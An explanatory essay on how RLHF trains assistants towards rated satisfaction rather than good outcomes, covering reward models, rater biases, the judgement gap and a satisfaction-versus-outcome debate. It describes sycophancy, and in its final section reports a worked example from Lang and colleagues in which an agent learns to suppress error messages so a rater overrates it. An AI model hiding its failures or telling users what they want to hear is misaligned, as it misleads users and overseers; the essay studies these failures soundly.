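# Proxy optimisation in RLHF: why assistants are trained towards user satisfaction and not towards the best outcome

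## How an assistant is trained on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that the second model predicts people will judge favourably. Early on, researchers applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and from 2019 they applied it to language models. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

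RLHF is appealing because nobody has to write down what a good answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. A reader can say which poem she prefers even though no formula will score them, and RLHF turns such preferences into something a training algorithm can use.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with slightly changed versions of the same methods. The InstructGPT datasets were small by today's standards, but the training stages are still recognisable.

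### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gave one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained with RLHF and other methods after pretraining, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

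In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy, which is a probability distribution π(y | x) over the possible answers y to a prompt x. Every training stage after pretraining changes these probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers, and trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The task is still next-token prediction, but the text now takes the form of a question and a reply. The model learns the format and manner of an assistant from this text. However, a single demonstration gives it no information about which of two passable answers is better.

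### Comparisons and the reward model

That information comes from comparisons, which also take less work to produce, since people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine answers from their models and asked for a ranking. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

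Some datasets hold ratings of single answers from 1 to 5 instead of rankings, and many chat applications collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from users. Developers still commonly train on rankings. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer in a pair therefore need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

The next stage fits a reward model to these choices. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the learned reward r(x, y). In practice it is a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it puts out a score instead of a next token. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ as

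P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A difference of 0.5 gives 1 / (1 + 0.607), a win rate of about 62% for the answer with the higher score; a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Put another way, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Only differences carry information. Adding 10 to every score would leave every predicted choice as it was, so a reward of 3 means nothing until one knows what the competing answers scored. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving their contractors' own demonstrations an average reward of 0.)

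Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the algorithm minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen answer scores 0.5 higher than the rejected one, this loss is 0.47. If it scores 0.5 lower, the loss is 0.97, and the algorithm adjusts the weights more. The finished reward model predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied its training data about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two contractors agreed with each other. It predicted the choices of other contractors about 70% of the time.

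### Optimising the policy

The last stage needs no new human judgements. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues did this with 31,000 prompts and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In the standard set-up, each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, so the calculation does not include what the user does next.

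Training does not chase the score without limit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective, for each prompt x, in a form equivalent to this:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average learned reward of the answers that the policy π produces. In the second term, π₀ is the policy before this stage, usually the fine-tuned model, and is called the reference policy or base policy. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. To calculate it, we divide the probability of each answer π produces by that answer's probability under π₀, then average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes large when π often gives answers that π₀ would almost never have given.

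The penalty exists because a reward model is only an approximation fitted to human judgements, and a strong optimiser will find answers that score well without being good. Lambert reports that when optimisation goes wrong, models repeat themselves, switch languages mid-answer or fill the answer with special characters.

The parameter β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes the policy towards high-reward answers. A larger β shrinks the penalty and so increases the pressure. Lambert, like Ouyang and colleagues, instead multiplies the penalty by β, so in those formulas a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. Below, β follows the convention of Shapira and colleagues.

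The objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the old probability of each answer, multiplies it by e^(β·r(x, y)), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose π₀ gives just two answers to a prompt, each half the time, and one of them has a learned reward 0.5 higher than the other. The optimum then looks like this:

| β | Share of the higher-scoring answer | KL divergence from π₀ |
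|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.65 |

At β = 1 the policy gives the higher-scoring answer exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts raters will prefer it. At β = 10 it gives that answer almost every time, although the raters are split 62 to 38. Real training only approximates this optimum, because PPO changes the network's weights in many small steps and cannot set each answer's probability separately. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, has the same objective but trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

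Best-of-N applies the same kind of pressure without further training of the policy. The system draws N answers from the policy, scores each with the reward model and shows the user the highest-scoring one. N, like β, sets the strength of the pressure. The chance of drawing at least one answer from the top tenth of the policy's answers by reward is 10% with one draw, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen.

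RLHF succeeded in producing answers that raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of the improvement was in accuracy. On tasks where the answer should rest entirely on a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%).

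### Human approval among other signals

Developers have since added much to this recipe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) noted in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that some preference data came from AI systems instead of human raters. DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of correctness, and added preference-based reward models at the end to refine it. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of "post-training", which means everything done to a model after pretraining.

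OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) similarly describes training ChatGPT, a deployed assistant, by reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources. The considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. According to OpenAI, the relative weighting of the signals shapes how the model behaves, but the company did not publish the weights. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell how much of a current assistant's character comes from human approval.

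### Outcome, rating and reward

Training an assistant on human judgements involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a man finds a damp patch on his bedroom wall. He tells an assistant that he is going to paint over it and asks which paint to buy. One answer recommends a stain-blocking paint. Another advises him to find out where the water is coming from before he paints.

Outcome quality is how things go for the user, judged by his own considered interests, after he acts on the answer. Here, that means whether the wall is dry in spring and what it cost him to dry it. User satisfaction is how he rates the answer when he reads it or soon after, or how a contractor rates it in his place. The learned reward is the reward model's prediction of that rating. If the model gives 1.2 to the advice about the water and 0.7 to the advice about the paint, it predicts that about 62 raters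 in 100 would choose the advice about the water.

The rating and the prediction can both match what would happen to the wall, even though neither includes a measurement of it. A rater who knows something about damp will probably rank the two answers by how well they would work, and a reward model trained on the ratings of many such people may learn to do the same.

Training maximises the learned reward, but the man needs a good outcome. The learned reward is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the quantity they want. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. His own version was that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Theory and experiment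 are needed to determine how soon a particular proxy fails, and under how much pressure, because neither version specifies this.

The failure of most interest in RLHF is sycophancy, which means endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear when accuracy or sound judgement speaks against it. For example, recommending a paint to cover a water stain is sycophantic if water is still coming through the wall, but good advice if a plumber has mended the pipe and only the stain is left. Agreement-seeking is a broader term for a learned tendency to favour answers that side with the user's stated or implied view, whether or not that view is right. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy by computing how often a policy's answers endorse a false belief conveyed in the prompt. This excludes errors that a model would make with no hint of what the user thinks.

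The literature uses "sycophancy" more loosely. Sharma and colleagues use it for responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones, and also for seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which covers flattery about a poem as well as agreement about a fact. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who will do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", regardless of the long-term consequences. In their review, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five core ways of measuring sycophancy, so figures from different studies are often not comparable. They also object that the ordinary word implies calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presupposes a human motive. The definition by endorsement avoids this problem because it covers only the answers a policy gives, not why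 it gives them.

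## What the helpfulness signal measures

Developers use the word "helpfulness" for several kinds of data that train or test an assistant: contractors' comparisons of two answers, users' thumbs-up ratings, and language models' grades of other models' answers. These measure different things and are based on different amounts of information about the person who needs help.

### Five sources of feedback

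In their instructions to paid annotators, Ouyang and colleagues asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. They defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. The annotators put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. In borderline cases in those evaluations, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

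Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer from the text what somebody else wanted. They could not see how the answer would be used. For a time they also marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers.

Other annotators write the prompts themselves. In Bai, Jones and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not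 work. The workers were paid to hold these conversations, so many of them presumably did not plan to act on the advice.

People paid to compare AI answers can work quickly. In *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like language in AI answers, participants chose which of two responses they preferred. They could move on after 20 seconds and were told to expect about 45 seconds per item. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of answers for quality. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair.

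Users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button know their own situations far better than a contractor does. But they aren't asked to judge anything in particular, so a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, kind or short. They have no time limit, but they can also ignore the button, so the data come only from people who cared enough to press it. OpenAI added this signal to the training of its GPT-4o model in 2025, and considers it often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. The man with the damp bedroom wall might give one as soon as he reads the name of a good paint, and no one will ask him in spring whether the wall is still damp.

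In a side-by-side vote, a user sends a prompt, reads answers from two models and picks one. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by such votes, and OpenAI collects them from a small number of users when it tests an update. Users can compare the two answers directly, but they vote before following the advice in either. Their votes may also reflect how much they enjoyed the conversation. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised models, participants used separate sliders to rate their conversations for preference and for how engaging they were, and the two ratings tended to rise together.

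Usage data, such as message counts and retention (the share of users who come back), involve no judgement of an answer. They cover weeks or months, so they could in principle reflect the consequences of advice. For example, someone whose wall is still damp may stop asking for advice. But people also come back out of habit, and a person whose problem is solved may have no reason to return. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a business customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people might not want.

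An AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt with one or more answers and scores or ranks them according to written instructions. It can draw on more factual knowledge than most crowdworkers have, but it has no information about the user beyond the text. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, compared OpenAI's o3 model with 468 crowdworkers who assessed 900 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the crowd's average score was 0.583, while individual crowdworkers' agreement with the average of the others was 0.320. When the researchers inspected disagreements between the model and the crowd, they tended to agree with the model, and they suspected that the workers knew too little or had spent too little time.

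Recent datasets often combine human and AI judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model whose developers first built a set of human-verified comparisons. Language models then labelled further comparisons, guided by the human labels and by similar verified examples. This procedure reproduced the verified labels more often than people or language models did alone, but those labels were still human judgements of a piece of text.

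### How far raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 73% of the time, and a second group, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and language models agreed with one another on more than 90%.

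Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Suppose each rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability p on every pair. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.84, and 80% to about 0.89. This conversion is rough because real comparisons vary in difficulty. It implies that a single rater would depart from the majority on roughly one pair in six at 73% agreement, or one in nine at 80%. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons had just one rater, for reasons of cost.

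Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, since they may want different things from an answer. Agreement does not show that raters are right, because they may all have fallen for the same fluent mistake. This also applies to the high agreement among AI judges, since models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

Some of these judgements may not be preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, the inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, whereas random answers would largely cancel out over many raters. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.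 The figure for helpfulness could be higher or lower.

### Two gaps between outcome and reward

The learned reward can differ from outcome quality for two reasons. A rating may not reflect how things turn out for the user (the judgement gap), and the reward model may mispredict the rating (the prediction gap). More data of the same kind narrows only the prediction gap, as the mathematics of reward-model training shows.

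Suppose a share p of raters would choose the advice about finding the water over the advice about paint. Let d be the learned reward of the water advice minus that of the paint advice. The average training loss on this pair is

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d)).

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the predicted share of raters, σ(d), approaches the true share, p. If p is 62%, a sample of 100 raters estimates it with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 with about half a point.

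This calculation does not include the state of the wall. Suppose that 95 in 100 of the same raters would have chosen the water advice if they had first lived with the results of both answers. The 33-point difference between 62 and 95 is the judgement gap, and adding more raters does not reduce it. If most raters had preferred the paint, extra data would have made the reward model reproduce that preference more closely.

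More data helps a reward model average out the random mistakes of individual raters. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' judgements, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Averaging does not remove mistakes that most raters share. To reduce those, developers need different data, for example from raters who know more.

The prediction gap shrinks in practice. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were also very well calibrated, so differences in their scores closely matched how often people chose each answer. The models were worse at telling two good answers apart, and the researchers claimed this calibration only for answers like those in the training data.

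It isn't always clear which gap caused a given failure. In one test, a reward model scored a polished account of US presidential elections, which gave the wrong number of electors, much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. The crowdworkers might have made the same choice, in which case the model had learned their mistake. But the researchers had written the polished account by hand, and the reward model had trained only on text by language models, so it may have mispredicted the crowdworkers' choice.

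### Length and confidence

Researchers can measure some of the tendencies that raters share. Raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, and they also respond to an answer's length and tone.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with what they reward. After controlling for the prompt, the model and the answer's position, it found that length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey of people's priorities had not asked about length. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points. The same increase in relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, in lists and headings with 1.93, and in coherence with 1.58. Signs of caution made almost no difference, and refusals or disclaimers were associated with lower ratings.

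A longer answer may deserve a higher rating because it contains more. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves, which is roughly what one would expect of sensible readers. The overall preference for length is also modest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an estimate in which a language model instructed to prefer longer answers matched about 57% of human votes in Chatbot Arena, compared with 50% expected by chance. But even a slight preference could matter when training optimises strongly for it. Correcting for length may not solve the problem, because according to the same paper the correction is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence.

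The evidence on confidence is more troubling, because it concerns truth. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models write either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, with directions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, they obtained these shares of answers with a factual error:

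| Tone of the answer | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers put the three tones in the reverse of the researchers' order. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which explains part of the difference in true error rates. The researchers also admit that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. Even so, the crowdworkers missed about nine in ten errors when the tone was confident, which makes them a poor check on confident answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, although readers may call an answer assertive because they think it is good.

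This matters for advice about damp because nobody can tell from a chat message where the water is coming from. An honest answer has to include some doubt, whereas an answer about paint can be confident throughout.

AI judges have similar biases. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, measured a length bias of 17.3% in AI judges and 12.9% in people. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests AI judges for biases including a preference for assertive answers and a preference for answers that seem to have majority support.

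### What ratings get right

Ratings still carry a good deal of information about quality. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. They also had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error and another group give overall scores. Six of the ten types lowered the overall score, and the other four rarely occurred. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and distortions of the user's text lowered it much less.

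Reward models can become good at identifying the better of two answers. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, and it scored the better answer higher 86% of the time. People averaged 75% on the same test.

The most convincing evidence comes from tests that do not depend on anyone's approval. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Training on ratings therefore improved accuracy, at least where the right answer was already known. Some of this gain may be due to the instructions contractors received to look for truthfulness.

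Raters seem to be most reliable about what they can see on the page, such as a refusal, and less reliable about factual errors, which take work to check. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Is satisfaction the right target?

Suppose developers could measure satisfaction perfectly. They would still have to decide whether to maximise it.

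One side of this dispute holds that assistants should be trained towards user satisfaction, because people are the best judges of their own good. The user knows his budget, his tastes and how much risk he can live with. A developer who optimises for outcomes instead replaces the user's idea of a good life with the developer's own, which is paternalistic, and does so for millions of people at once. Suppose a woman wants help with a letter resigning from a safe job to open a bakery. An assistant trained to maximise her expected income would try to talk her out of it, and she could fairly object that she had only asked for help with the letter.

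This is a good argument against letting companies choose people's goals, but a weaker defence of training on ratings, partly because the rater is often not the user. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF annotators typically judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than report what they would want as users. When a contractor does the rating, the user has no say in it, so replacing the contractor's opinion with a measure of how things went for the user takes no authority away from the user.

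The argument also confuses goals with means. The man with the damp wall is the authority on whether he wants a dry bedroom and what he will pay for it, but not on where the water is coming from. His rating of an answer reflects both what he wants and what he believes about the leak. If he gives the paint advice a thumbs-up because he wrongly believes the leak has stopped, respect for his goals is a reason to discount that rating.

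The other side of the dispute distinguishes what people approve of in the moment from what they judge to be in their interest after reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that what people say they prefer depends on when one asks them, and that preferences change as people learn and reflect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that preferences exist in layers over different spans of time, so a system aligned to a snapshot may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. It adds that a system may satisfy expressed preferences by shaping what people want.

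One remedy is to aim at informed preferences, meaning what the user would want if he knew more. This works well for the wall, where the missing information is a plain fact. It works less well for the bakery, because the woman's values may change with her circumstances, whether she comes to love the life or regret it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that informed preferences do not settle such cases, because neither the earlier nor the later self is simply better informed. Someone also has to estimate the user's informed preferences, and that estimate could be the developer's or the model's opinion presented as the user's, so the charge of paternalism still has some force.

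Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aiming for the standards of a good assistant instead of anyone's preferences. A good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It also gives weight to the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself. On this account, the assistant should tell the man about the water and, if he still wants to paint, help him choose a paint. It should make sure the woman knows what she is risking, then write a good letter.

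Giving people unwelcome information still leaves the decision to them, which answers much of the charge of paternalism. It does cause some annoyance, especially to a man who has already had a plumber visit. The two sides also disagree less about everyday tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward can be a reasonable guide in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh the considerations against each other.

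Their proposal to train assistants to comply with human judgements about good assistance changes the question that raters answer, but it does not close the judgement gap. A rater deciding whether the assistant served the man well still sees only a prompt and an answer, and does not know whether the pipe is leaking.

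## Why the best outcome cannot be seen when an answer is given

The rater in the damp-wall case lacks one fact about a pipe, which a plumber could supply. Other gaps are harder to fill. An answer's value depends partly on what happens later, and partly on what would have happened otherwise. Only the user knows some of the relevant facts, and the rater can see others but finds them too hard to judge. These obstacles affect the model, the rater and the developer differently, so a remedy for one obstacle may not help with another.

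### Four obstacles

The simplest obstacle is delay. Suppose a man asks an assistant about a stain on his wall and paints over it in October. Whether the stain comes back may not be clear until March, so when the assistant answers, the model, the rater and the developer have no result to go on. The developer could ask the man in spring, but by then his rating of the answer may already be in the training data.

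First reactions don't seem to predict later well-being reliably, so the delay before results appear matters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user with AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI improved mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points more, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions and psychosocial health did not improve. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot raised momentary well-being more than writing a journal did, but left open whether the effect lasts.

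First reactions can also be too negative. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 people in the UK a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than the control group, but the difference had gone two to three weeks later.

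Even after someone acts on an answer, nobody can observe what would have happened with a different one. Suppose a man follows an assistant's advice to paint over a damp patch, and the wall stays dry. He cannot know whether looking for a leak would have wasted a weekend. A developer cannot know this for any one person either, and can only estimate average effects by randomly giving different answers to different people and following them up.

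In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies, but a developer without data from the hobby group would have concluded that the advice worked. About 76% of the people who discussed a problem later reported following the advice. On a five-point scale, they rated how much it had helped them about one point higher than people who had not followed it. The difference was just as large in the hobby group. Perhaps people who follow advice of any kind are more willing to change their lives, or to tell researchers that things have improved.

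Results also depend on the user's circumstances and later choices. If the man doesn't think to mention that a plumber fixed the pipe last week, the model, a contractor and the developer all lack that fact. Even he can't be sure what he will do with the advice. That may depend on how well the advice is justified. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

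Missing facts can make a sound general answer useless. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* warns that generic security advice can sound reassuring and still miss the threat a person faces. In its example, a chatbot confidently recommends a VPN, which hides internet traffic, to someone who has asked for help with a stalker. More information about the user helps a little. When Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to participants' personal details and questionnaire answers, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of those it advised without this access. The first group's well-being at follow-up was also slightly better than the second's, but no better than the hobby group's.

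Sometimes the rater has all the relevant information but lacks the skill or time to check it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. The rater can read every line and still not know whether the proof is correct. This obstacle lies with the rater, since the model may well have produced a valid proof and the developer can hire a mathematician to check it. Lang and Forré add that someone who fully understands a result may still be unable to put a number on how much she values it. The woman who wants to open a bakery might have this difficulty even with a perfect forecast of the bakery's accounts.

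### What the assistant does when it answers

A deployed assistant generates its answer one token at a time, using probabilities learned in training. Normally, no reward model scores the finished answer for how much the user will like it, though a developer can add a step that does this, such as best-of-N. Many current models first write out some reasoning, which may include a forecast of the answer's consequences, but they generate that reasoning from the same learned probabilities.

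Training selects for answers to other people's prompts that score well. The deployed model then produces answers of that kind, whether or not anyone will rate them. It is therefore misleading to picture the assistant as foreseeing both a good outcome and a good rating and then choosing the rating.

This learned tendency can respond only to information available to the model when it answers. The man's message says that he is going to paint over the patch, so the policy, the rater and the reward model all have access to his view, but not to the state of the wall in spring. If raters reward answers that side with the user, the training algorithm can pick up the pattern directly, because the user's view, the answer and the score are all in the data. The later state of the wall is not in the data, so it can influence training only through what raters and the model have already learned about damp.

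An assistant can still give good advice without knowing the outcome. A doctor doesn't know how her patient will be next year either, so she recommends the treatment with the best expected result given what she knows. One can't reasonably ask more of an assistant. A problem arises when the answer with the best expected result is not the one that people rate highest.

### An invented plan

For example, suppose a user wants to put his savings into a friend's business and asks an assistant what it thinks. The plan has a 30% chance of success, which he would value at 100 points in his own considered judgement, and a 70% chance of failure, which he would value at −60. Investing is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12 points on average, while not investing is worth 0.

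The assistant can endorse the plan or warn against it. Suppose 80% of users in this position go ahead after an endorsement and 30% after a warning. An endorsement is then worth 0.8 × (−12) = −9.6 points and a warning 0.3 × (−12) = −3.6. Users rate both answers from 1 to 5 as soon as they have read them.

| Per 100 users | After an endorsement | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and succeed | 24 | 9 |
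| Go ahead and fail | 56 | 21 |
| Stay out | 20 | 70 |
| Average result per user | −9.6 points | −3.6 points |
| Average rating | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The warning is better by 6 points per user, but the endorsement gets higher ratings. If a developer used these ratings directly as rewards, and the policy began by giving each answer half the time, the optimal policy at β = 4 would endorse the plan 97% of the time.

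Later follow-up might not correct the mistake. Per 100 users, the endorsement produces 24 grateful success stories and the warning only 9. The main benefit of the warning is that 35 fewer people fail, but those people don't know that it kept them from failing. Of the 70 who stay out after a warning, 49 would have failed and 21 would have succeeded, and each of them can believe he was one of the 21.

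Endorsing a plan is the better answer when its chance of success exceeds 37.5%, because going ahead is then the better choice on average. For a plan with a 40% chance, the endorsement would be better as well as more popular. But a user who cannot tell a 30% plan from a 40% plan has no reason to rate the endorsement differently in the two cases. His rating then contains no information about the chance of success, which determines which answer is better.

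### When the rater sees only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF does under partial observability, where a rater sees only part of what determines value. Their AI system acts in steps and passes through a sequence of states, s. The true return G(s) is the total value of that sequence to the rater. She sees only an observation O(s), where O is the observation function, and different sequences may produce the same observation.

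From what she sees, the rater forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind the observation. The return as it looks to her is the average of the true returns, weighted by this belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible sequences s′.

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater compares two observations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs as the score. Her choices then depend only on G_obs, so a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant. RLHF therefore favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, whereas the rater would want the policy with the highest average true return, written J.

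The main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The rater reads only a log of the commands' output. The agent can run the CUDA command with error messages suppressed, but hiding a failure subtracts a further point because the rater dislikes it. Suppose that when the log does not mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried and that it hid a failure.

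| What happened after the drivers went in | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Return as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent did not try | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time. Trying it with errors visible is worth (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 points, and it also appears to be worth 3.5. Trying it with errors suppressed is worth only (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 points but appears to be worth (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5, so RLHF selects the policy that hides errors.

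The rater in this example is already quite suspicious, since she thinks half of all silent logs conceal a failure. She still rates silence above a visible error, at −2 against −4. RLHF would favour visible errors only if she put the probability that a silent log hides a failure above 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding. With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. In simulations that varied the penalty and the rater's suspicion, the learned policy switched at exactly the threshold this formula predicts.

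Lang and colleagues describe such mistakes with two quantities. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero if there is no such excess. In the table, the rater overestimates the hidden failure by 3 points and underestimates the agent that did not try by 3 points. The error-hiding policy's overestimation error, averaged over successes and failures, is 1.5.

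They then define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. Hiding the error is an example. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return J are both lower than the reference policy's, so it gives up real value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

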